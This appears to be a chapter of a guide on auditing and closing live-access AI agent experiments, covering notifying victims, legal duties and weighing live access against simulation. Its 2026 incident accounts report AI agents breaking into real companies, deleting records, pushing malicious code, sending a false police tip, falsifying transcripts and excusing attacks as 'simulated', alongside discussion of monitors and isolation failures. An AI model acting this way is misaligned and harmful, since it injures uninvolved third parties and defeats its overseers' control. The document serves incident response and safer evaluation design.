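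The program's work drifted into studying the band's improvisation. To find the improvised part of a recording, it treated the first and last 90 seconds as composed and everything between as improvised. This was wrong for many songs, and Meiklejohn abandoned that work. A new attempt began on April 30 with written rules that excluded the 90-second shortcut.

On May 4, Meiklejohn told the program to delete every file from the abandoned attempt so they couldn't contaminate the new one. The program removed the scripts, reports, figures and data from the main project folder, but by then the new code was already using the same 90 seconds. The mistake had spread to analyses, figures, two draft blog posts and listening exercises by the time Meiklejohn stopped the second attempt on May 6.

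After Meiklejohn had cleared both attempts out of the project folder, an inventory on May 17 found 1,120 of their measurement files still in a shared storage area outside it. A later experiment had loaded 131 of these files to calculate one of its thresholds. Removing them changed the threshold only slightly and made no material difference to the results. But nobody could have known this without the inventory, because the program had kept no record of where each file came from.

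The two leftovers needed different searches. A search of the storage area could find the measurement files, which were still there. The 90-second rule was a number in new code, so deleting old files could not have removed it. To find it, someone had to read the code and ask where the number came from.

Meiklejohn proposes that every generated file include a history of its sources, and that every cleanup include a check that nothing derived from the deleted material remains in shared storage. This is worth building if a team reuses an agent's work. Suppose a subagent in the shop invented a supplier's price, and the team noticed and deleted the subagent's spreadsheet. The product page's price, the discount code and the offer to the designer might all still depend on that figure. The auditor can find these effects by adding a column to the effects register that lists what each effect relied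 on, then tracing forward from everything the team has deleted as wrong.

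## Repairing damage, telling those affected and reporting how the run was closed

An audit sometimes finds that a run affected someone who has never heard of the experiment. Suppose one of the shop's subagents guessed a supplier's password and looked through its order system. Even after the team stops the subagent, the supplier doesn't know that anyone got in, and someone else could guess the same password.

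### What the team owes a third party

The team owes the supplier notice, the facts it needs to check its own systems, repair or payment, and a contact who stays reachable.

The team has to notify someone who can act on the information. Many organisations list a security contact in a file called security.txt on their website. If there isn't one, the web host or a national cybersecurity agency can often pass a message on. An email from a stranger saying their AI has broken into the recipient's company looks like a scam, so the team should offer a way to check it, such as calling the team's organisation on its main number and asking for the sender.

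Sending a notice doesn't mean anyone has received it. Anthropic wrote that on July 27 it notified three organisations of its models' break-ins, but when it published its findings on July 30, it had reached only two and was still trying to reach the third. The effects register should record the day the team sent each notice and the day somebody answered.

The notice should let the supplier's staff search their own logs. For that they need:

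- the exact times, with the time zone
- the internet addresses from which the agent connected
- the accounts and passwords it used
- what it read, copied, changed or deleted
- what the team has already done and what it doesn't yet know

The team should not log in to the supplier's system to repair the damage itself, because it has no more right to be there than the agent had and could overwrite evidence. It can offer money, copies of data and an engineer's time. If the supplier pays a consultant $150 an hour for 20 hours to check its system, the team should cover the $3,000 even if the consultant finds nothing, because the supplier would not otherwise have needed the check.

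Questions can arrive months later, for example when someone uses a password that the agent exposed. The contacts should therefore include a named person and a mailbox that several people read, and both should stay available for at least a year.

### From discovery to notice in 2026

The organisations that disclosed incidents in 2026 took very different amounts of time to tell the people affected.

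| Case | When the operator found out | When it told those affected | Days between | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's break-ins at three organisations | July 24 | July 27, reaching two at first | 3 for those two | July 30 |
| Anthropic's January break-in | August | By September 9 | 39 at most | September 9 |
| AISI's agents on GitHub | July 28 | By August 4 | 7 at most | August 4 |
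| Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police | September 28 | October 7 | 9 | October 9 |
| Google's break-ins at three companies | Late July at the latest, according to its testing partner | No date published | Unknown | September 18 |

The three days Anthropic took in July included a weekend. The company had stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, as soon as it saw signs that a model might have reached the internet, so none were running while it prepared the notices. Stopping the tests first is a good example for other teams to follow.

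AISI told GitHub about the incident before publishing its findings and notified the affected users through GitHub. This makes sense because a platform can reach people whose names and addresses the team doesn't know. AISI gives no dates for these notices or for those to other affected parties. It attributes the incident partly to its own choices about internet access and monitoring.

The nine days in the Philadelphia case are harder to justify. Anthropic, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, says it told the police "as soon as our technical review was complete". But the police needed only the time, the website, the text and the fact that no witness existed, all of which were available once someone had read the transcript. Anthropic gives the date as October 8, while CBS News and others give October 7. The two sides met on October 8, which probably accounts for the difference.

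The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic didn't know about the tip for 72 of the 81 days it took to report it, so most of this complaint is about auditing. The delay probably did no damage because the tip was sitting in a spam folder, but each extra day would have mattered if a detective had been looking for the person it described.

All the discovery dates in the table come from the organisations involved, and somebody may have noticed a problem earlier without recognising it. Casar (2026), a US congressman, made this point in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive. He cited OpenAI's admission that an internal team saw its models' unauthorised communication in late May but nobody escalated it. He also complained that Anthropic's reply to him didn't address his earlier question about whether anyone at the company or its testing partner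 saw unusual traffic before July 23. A closing report should give the date of the first warning sign and the date someone understood it.

The affected party can also find out first. Lowenstein Sandler notes that Hugging Face detected and disclosed the attack on its systems on July 16, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by then, so police and security staff could have spent those days looking for a human attacker.

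### Google's Gemini test

Google's case illustrates the difference between telling the victims and telling everyone else. In May, its Gemini model took part in a capture-the-flag exercise run by Irregular, the company that had also built the tests behind Anthropic's break-ins. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the fictional target shared its name with a real company and that the model had internet access by mistake. In one run, the model guessed passwords until one worked. In two others, it found login details in a public code repository and used them to enter other companies' systems. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real.

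Google confirmed this on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* approached it. Irregular says it notified the relevant AI companies in late July, so Google had apparently known for at least seven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), Google attributes the incident to "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment, meaning the model wasn't pursuing something its developer didn't want. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had "acted appropriately".

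This is a poor reason for staying silent. Whether a model is misaligned matters to people who study models, but a company whose password an agent has guessed needs to change it either way. Other developers that used the same kind of test could also have learned from an earlier announcement. A team should decide whether to disclose an incident based on its effect on outsiders, because the team can establish that effect long before it understands the model's reasons.

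Google may still have treated the three companies properly. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) quotes Adkins as saying that Google "ensured the three entities were made aware", and reports Google's view that they suffered no damage. Irregular also says the affected parties know. But neither Google nor Irregular has published the date of notification, and Adkins' wording doesn't specify who told the companies. When a contractor runs a test, the contract should name who will notify outsiders and set a deadline. Otherwise, each side may assume the other has done it.

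### The deleted records

Some damage has to be repaired as well as disclosed. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had taken credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found. According to a graphic in its September assessment, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Neither the July post nor the summary of the September assessment reports how many records were deleted or whether the company recovered them. Anthropic said in July that it was working to repair the damage with the two organisations it had made contact with.

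Whether deleted records can be restored depends heavily on when their owner learns of the deletion. Suppose a company backs up its database at 02:00 every night and keeps each backup for 30 days. At 15:30, an agent deletes 40 records, including 12 that customers created that morning after the backup ran. If the team tells the company the next day, the company can recover the other 28 from the backup. It should copy back only those rows, not the whole database.

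The 12 newer records aren't in any backup. But if the agent downloaded the data before deleting it, the team may have the only remaining copy in the run's transcript or on the test machine. The team should offer that copy to the company before wiping anything.

If the team waits 31 days, the company will already have discarded the backup that held the other 28. The delay makes a mostly reversible deletion irreversible unless the team still has its copy. The oldest of Anthropic's July incidents was at least 88 days old when Anthropic sent its notices, though it hasn't said whether that was the incident with the deletions.

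### Early notice or complete facts

A team that writes to a victim on the first day will get some things wrong, but waiting for a full investigation leaves the victim exposed in the meantime. Suppose an agent has left a stolen password on a public page, and each day there is a 2% chance that a stranger finds it. The chance that someone has found it is about 6% after three days and about 17% after nine.

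It is best to send the victim two messages. The first contains only the information the victim needs to protect itself and a list of what the team is still checking. The second follows when the investigation ends. A team should delay the first message only if it doesn't yet know whom to tell, or if sending it would cause harm, for example by alerting someone who is still using the stolen access.

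Anthropic's experience supports this. In September it corrected its hurried July analysis, but the two organisations it had contacted in July could replace their credentials without knowing what the models had believed. The company was right to tell them quickly, but it should have taken longer before publicly explaining the models' behaviour.

### Keeping evidence or deleting personal data

Records of what an agent did may contain customers' names, messages and passwords. Privacy law and ordinary decency are reasons to delete these records, but the victim, an insurer or a court may need them later.

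Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies ask which of their records would still exist 90 days later. Ninety days would have been too short for the incidents of 2026. Anthropic found its January break-in at least 182 days after it happened, so a team that deleted all its records after 90 days could not have investigated it.

As a compromise, the team can keep one encrypted copy that only two named people can open, and remove personal data from every other copy, including any that might end up in a model's training data. The team tells the victim that the encrypted copy exists, what it contains and when the team will delete it. If the victim wants it deleted sooner, the team should normally agree once the victim has whatever it needs, unless a lawyer advises that the law requires keeping the copy.

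### Naming victims or protecting them

Anthropic's October report didn't name the organisations whose websites its models had misused, because they had asked not to be named and naming them could have exposed weaknesses in their systems. The report also gave less detail than it otherwise would have, but Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts from the July incidents to protect the victims, so outsiders can't check its account. That is a good reason, but withholding them also protects Anthropic. Casar had asked the company for its logs and called its answer insufficient. He argued that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its assurance that its normal safeguards would have prevented the break-ins.

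An outside reviewer can ease this conflict. Anthropic gave METR access to the transcripts and let it interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. METR could confirm that each victim exists and has received notice, without publishing any names. A small team could ask another laboratory or its university's research ethics office to do the same.

By default, a team should publish its own name, the dates, the kind of damage and the number of victims, and let the victims decide whether to identify themselves. Anthropic's report described the recipient of the false tip only as a police department, and the Philadelphia police identified themselves in their own press release.

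### What the law requires

Several laws set deadlines for reporting incidents, but most lasting effects of an agent's run would trigger none of them.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models, to the state's emergency services office | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
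| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large developers of such models, to the state | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours |
| The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the personal data, to a regulator | Loss, alteration or exposure of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours after learning of it |
| California's data breach law | The business that owns the data, to the people concerned | A stranger obtains certain unencrypted data, such as a name with a social security number | 30 days |

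SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The third is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

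Anthropic's break-ins probably meet none of these. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model can count as a catastrophic risk, but only at that scale of harm, and nobody reported deaths, injuries or anything near $1 billion in losses. The false police tip falls much further short. OpenAI's July incident comes closest because some of its agents falsified parts of their transcripts, but it isn't clear that this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

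As amended in 2026, the RAISE Act closely follows California's definition, so its shorter deadline would make little difference in these cases. Neither law covers a team that only uses someone else's model, as the shop's team does. Reports under both laws go to the state, so a developer could comply with both without ever telling a company that its agent had deleted the company's records.

Breach-notification law is more likely to apply, because the GDPR treats the accidental or unlawful destruction of personal data as a breach even if nobody else has seen the data. But the duty to report normally falls on the organisation that held the data, which in these cases is the victim. The team's notice may therefore start the victim's 72-hour reporting deadline, and a vague notice would leave the victim without the details it needs to report. If the shop's agent exposed the data of the shop's own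 customers, the team would have to report the breach.

Computer-misuse laws generally punish unauthorised access but don't require anyone to report it. The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers intentional access without authorisation, and the basic offence under the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires knowing that the access is unauthorised. A team that believed its agent was in a sealed test would therefore have a strong defence to a criminal charge, but a much weaker one if it learned what was happening and let the run continue. A US victim can also sue, but usually only if it lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating counts towards that amount, but the supplier's $3,000 check would not be enough by itself.

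Knowledge also matters for false statements. Pennsylvania makes it a crime for people to give police supposed information about an offence when they know they have none, but there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it.

Lowenstein Sandler points out that breaking a platform's terms may be the most immediate legal problem, and GitHub confirmed that AISI's agents had broken its terms. The team should also read its insurance policy, because many insurers expect prompt notice of anything that could lead to a claim. These concerns don't justify delaying a warning. A lawyer can help a team describe what its agent did without conceding liability, and this should take less than nine days.

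### What published experiments report about closing

Knowing how earlier experiments were closed helps people plan new ones. The write-ups of the best-known experiments with live access include some of this information, but they weren't written as closing reports.

| Item | What the experiments have published | What a closing report would add |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Agents in AI Village used their own mailboxes. Those that Shapira and colleagues studied had accounts with the mail service ProtonMail and the chat service Discord | Which accounts are closed and who controls the rest |
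| Money | Anthropic described Project Vend's discounts, refunds and store credit. A local report put Andon Market's remaining budget at $60,000 in September | What the shop still owes to each supplier and customer |
| Published content | AI Village put its agents' activity, including sent emails, on a public replay page | What is still online and why |
| Running jobs | Shapira and colleagues gave two different accounts of how their agents' longest conversation ended | How and when each script and scheduled job stopped |
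| Notice to outsiders | AI Village published an account of its agents' false emails to charities and journalists | Whom the team contacted directly, and when |
| Later audit | AI Village counted those emails and checked them for false statements. Shapira and colleagues published chat logs that others can check | The date of the audit, the records used and what it found |

Researchers may have cleaned up after a run even if their report doesn't mention it. Deleting one of the virtual machines in Shapira and colleagues' study takes a minute, and few researchers would think it worth mentioning. Deleting the machine would stop any script still looping on it but would leave the ProtonMail accounts open. Setting up those accounts took a lot of human help, so people on the project may well have the passwords and could close them just as easily.

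Some experiments also had not yet closed. Project Vend went on to a second phase, AI Village moved its agents from one goal to the next, and Andon Market was still open when journalists last reported on it. The people running a long experiment can still publish an interim report whenever they change models or tasks, because earlier promises are easiest to lose track of then.

The list should fit the experiment. CRUX, a research project that gives agents long real-world tasks, had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it on the App Store. The report on such a run should cover the developer account, its yearly fee, the listing, and what happens to copies on people's phones, which usually keep working after the app is removed from the store.

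### A closing report for the shop

A closing report can fit on one page. This one covers the simplest version of the shop, in which the subscription and the logo were the only costs and no agent broke into anything. The team wrote it on day 65, after its second audit.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Five days, ending at 18:00 on day 5. One agent and 3 subagents, with access to email, payments and the web |
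| Effects | 25 in total. The register listed 23, and the team found 2 more accounts through the mailbox and the password store |
| Scheduled jobs | Deleted both on day 5. Neither had run again by day 12 |
| Subagents | Stopped all 3 on day 5 |
| Accounts | Deleted 3, transferred 2 to the project lead, and emptied 1 but kept it to protect its name |
| Published content | Deleted the product page on day 5. A web archive still has a copy and hasn't answered a request to remove it |
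| Emails | All 11 reached their recipients. On day 6 the project lead told 4 suppliers who were expecting an answer that the shop had closed. The other 7 emails needed no follow-up |
| Agreements | The designer delivered the logo on day 9, and the team paid the full $120 on day 10 |
| Money | Paid $162: $40 for the subscription, a $2 currency fee and $120 for the logo. Received a $40 refund. Net cost $122 |
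| Notice | On day 6 the project lead told the designer and the 4 suppliers that an AI agent had written to them |
| Legal reports | None required. The team didn't develop the model, and the audits found no loss or exposure of personal data |
| Audits | Days 12 and 65, using the transcripts, mail server log, card statement and cloud bill |
| Irreversible effects | What the 11 recipients read, including the top price that one supplier now knows, and any copies of the product page |
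| Unknown | Nobody kept the network log from the subagents' machine on day 3, so the audits may have missed something there |
| Contact | The project lead's name and phone number, and a mailbox that two people will read for a year |

The entry for unknowns is the easiest to leave out, but a stranger with an unexplained message from day 3 would need it more than any other entry. If the team later learns of another effect, it should add the effect with the date, keep the original entry visible, and send the new version to everyone who received the first.

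## Deciding when lasting effects rule out live access

Suppose the team that closed the shop wants to repeat the experiment 20 times to see how often an agent makes a profit. The agent could act on the open internet again, use only a few real services, or work in a simulation where programs play the suppliers and customers. The team has to weigh the lasting harm that live runs might do against what it wouldn't learn from a simulation.

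### Estimating the harm

A rough estimate is:

expected lasting harm = N × u × s × h

Here N is the number of runs, and u is the share of runs in which the agent causes an outside effect that the team didn't allow. The share of those effects that nobody can undo is s, and the average harm from each irreversible effect is h. Emails and purchases that someone approved don't count, because the team decided on those separately.

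If u is 5%, s is 50% and h is $2,000, the expected lasting harm is $50 per run, or $1,000 over 20 runs.

The formula assumes one effect per affected run, which is often too few. In AISI's July incident, 10 affected runs contained 19 unsanctioned actions, so a team using those figures should multiply the result by 1.9. The value of s also depends on how quickly someone finds the effect, which took more than two months in several of the 2026 cases. It should therefore be the share of effects that nobody can undo by the time they are found.

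The average harm per effect, h, is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose 99 effects in 100 do $100 of harm and the other does $200,000. The average is about $2,100, but a team that has seen only 30 effects will probably have seen none of the $200,000 ones and will estimate h as $100.

The estimate also doesn't show who bears the harm. A team may reasonably risk $1,000 of its own money for an interesting result, but it has much less right to risk that much of a supplier's money, because the supplier gets nothing from the experiment and never agreed to it.

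### The rates from 2026

The incidents of 2026 provide several possible values for u.

| Runs | Runs with unsanctioned effects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's test, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| AISI's test, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 20.9% |
| AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| AISI's test, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| Anthropic's first review | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% |

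The estimate for 20 runs is about $4,200 with the Mythos 5 rate and 85 cents with the rate from Anthropic's review. The estimates differ by a factor of nearly 5,000, mostly because the two rates measure different things.

Every run in AISI's test had an open internet connection. Anthropic counted every run in which it believed Claude could have obtained one, though many of these may have had no working connection. AISI counted any action against real people or organisations that went beyond the test, while Anthropic's review counted only break-ins. The tasks also differed, and AISI found that in a number of its runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the permitted scope. Red Sky Alliance, a security group that summarised the incident, notes that AISI calls its figure a count, not a rate.

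None of these numbers is a good estimate for the shop. Its agent would have its normal safeguards, which both organisations had switched off, and nobody would be asking it to break into anything, so its rate of break-ins should be far lower than 20.9%. But u could be far higher if it includes false statements to strangers, because many of AI Village's emails contained them.

The zero in the table is also weak evidence. The 44 clean runs covered five models, averaging about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8% chance of nine clean ones. As a rule of thumb, after n clean and independent runs, a team can be 95% confident only that the true rate of misbehavior is below about 3/n, which is 15% for 20 runs.

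### Why a rate doesn't carry over to a better model

UK AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Meanwhile, the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every few months, as it reported in 2026.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models in 100 simulated security challenges. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge, and another AI model simulated responses from the internet. The researchers counted how often an agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

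| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 didn't go through with an attack, the main reason they gave in their reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create a GitHub account. The other five models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 therefore has a clean record partly because of what it couldn't do, and a more capable model with the same inclinations would have a worse record. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because it hit its text limit before finishing 153 of its 200 runs.

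The three Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 show that greater capability doesn't always make things worse, though Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models behave better or are better at recognising a test. Either way, a team that changes models has to estimate u again.

### The case for live access

The real internet contains situations that nobody thought to simulate. Before July, for example, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and its pre-release checks gave no warning of behaviour as bad as Mythos 5's. It discovered this behaviour from runs that had reached the internet by accident. Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its tests, but thinks other gaps probably remain.

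This is a good reason to expect surprises but a weaker reason to allow live access. The company learned about the gap through harm to organisations that had not consented, and it was able to study the behaviour afterwards in a simulation. Accidental discoveries also depend on somebody reading the transcripts, and in this case nobody did for months.

AISI had a more specific reason for allowing live internet access: real attackers have it, so a test without it could understate what a model can do. But AISI gave its agents access so they could download tools, and a local copy of the usual software registries, set up to refuse uploads, would have met most of that need. The local copy would not have shown how an agent searches for information about a live target, as real attackers do.

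Some questions do need a real third party. For example, no simulation can establish whether Apple's reviewers would accept the iPhone app that CRUX's agent built. Even then, the agent could build the app and prepare the listing offline, and a person could inspect both before submitting them. This would make the experiment slightly less realistic but remove nearly all of the risk to strangers.

Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, argues for testing models hard before public release, but this isn't an argument for live access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the company's tests as controlled simulations and the internet connection as unintended.

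### The case against it

In several of the cases at AISI, the agent came close to succeeding. The institute concedes that the outcome depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Red Sky Alliance says it was lucky that GitHub doesn't run automatic checks on a newcomer's proposed code until a maintainer approves them, which gave the maintainer a chance to catch the malicious proposal. Another site might have run the code immediately.

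For break-ins, a defender of live access can reasonably reply that AISI found no real-world harm and that these were security tests with the safeguards off. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

The argument is less convincing for milder effects. Anthropic's October report covers internal use as well as tests, and includes cases where Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone's server. These cases suggest that u may not be small in ordinary runs, and that the low total harm so far is due more to a low h.

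### What a simulation can show

A simulation can't hurt a stranger, but its results can be hard to interpret, as AISI's attempt to replay its own incident shows. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary the agent had been working from just before it submitted the malicious code, and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They added as many as 16 facts indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. One copy of the model continued the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the tool results. Another answered direct questions about whether an attack would hurt anyone.

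When asked, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would be harmful and out of scope once it had about four added facts. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with 16 added facts. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently launched attacks that, when asked, they said would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, which may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test.

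Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, but many of its reasons for this claim were poor. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it cited the clock showing 2026, which was the correct year.

Anthropic built its own simulation, in which the only solution to the exercise was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world.

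The same two models attempted an attack in 1% and 0.3% of runs in AISI's simulated challenges. Two simulations of similar situations gave rates that differ by a factor of 30 to 100, so neither simulation provides a safe value for u.

The measured rate can be too high or too low. A model that identifies its targets as fake may do things it wouldn't do to real people, which raises the rate. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated, so its 32% is particularly hard to interpret. But a model that detects signs that its conduct is being tested may behave unusually well, which lowers the rate. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

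A model's claim that its setting is simulated is a poor excuse, since Mythos 5 made the same claim while attacking real people. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation 0.76% of the time during real internal work. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model says that nothing is real.

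Bad behaviour in a simulation is a good reason to refuse a model live access, but good behaviour there is not enough reason to grant it, because the model may have recognised the test.

### What Anthropic and AISI decided

Both organisations have moved away from open access. In August, Anthropic asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run cyber tests without internet access by default. The test environment may connect only to the model, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

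Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October, after finding the false police tip and the other unintended actions. The measure is blunt but sensible. It is worth checking for a later announcement before citing the suspension as current policy.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. The test that went wrong was an exception, because the institute already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, announced that the institute had tightened internet access, added monitoring of tests as they run and changed how it designs them. The institute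 could then resume most of its testing.

OpenAI has also changed its procedures. CyberScoop reports that the company will assess outside testers' requests to turn on internet access for its models.

### Which limits hold

Limiting an agent to a small budget and a few accounts doesn't guarantee that live access is safe. In the shop example, an agent with $500 could commit the team to $999. The malicious package on PyPI is a stronger example because it cost nothing, yet it reached 15 systems in about an hour.

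Mythos 5 first looked for money to get a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. It tried to use credentials for payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. Having no budget slowed the agent down but didn't stop it. Submitting the false police tip required no money or account.

Limits work better if they block the route to the outside world and the agent can't change them.

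| Limit | What it can prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| No connection except to the model | Almost every outside effect | A configuration mistake or an unknown flaw in the isolation |
| Downloads from a local copy only | Uploads, messages and purchases | The agent finds another connection |
| A monitor that blocks actions before they happen | Actions it recognises as out of scope | Harm that looks like ordinary work |
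| A person's approval for every outward action | Most unwanted messages, accounts and promises | A tired reviewer, or a route that bypasses approval |
| Written instructions | Some deliberate misconduct | The agent ignores or misreads them |
| A small budget | Large direct payments | Promises and free services |
| Few accounts | Misuse of the team's own accounts | The agent registers more |

Cutting the connection is the most effective of these, but the team has to test that the isolation works, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents both reached the internet from environments that were supposed to be isolated. Anthropic now advises testers to have the model try to break out before the real test begins, under close supervision and with no internet access even if it succeeds. It also advises confirming that the agent can solve the task by permitted means, because an agent that can't is more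 likely to try other means.

Monitors that block actions are promising. Anthropic reports that its new monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, and that the filter in its coding tool's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. But these were all cases Anthropic already knew about.

Instructions help considerably, but not enough. When Järviniemi and colleagues added an explicit section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, down from all 25. They put the instruction in the agent's summary of its earlier work, and it might work better in the main prompt. Anthropic recommends writing "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the second statement turns out to be false, the agent has a reason to doubt that anything it can reach is real.

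### Choosing for a particular run

Lasting effects should rule out live access when one unsanctioned action could seriously hurt a stranger and only the agent's own restraint would prevent it. A security test with the safeguards off meets both conditions, so it belongs in a sealed simulation. If the test needs current software, the team can copy it in beforehand.

The shop doesn't meet it, provided that a person approves each email, account and purchase. But the question doesn't require 20 live runs. The team could run all 20 in simulation and then two with real suppliers and customers. At the rates assumed earlier, this would cut the expected lasting harm from $1,000 to $100, before counting the benefit of approval. If the real suppliers answer very differently from the simulated ones, the team can use their replies to improve the simulation before considering a third live run.
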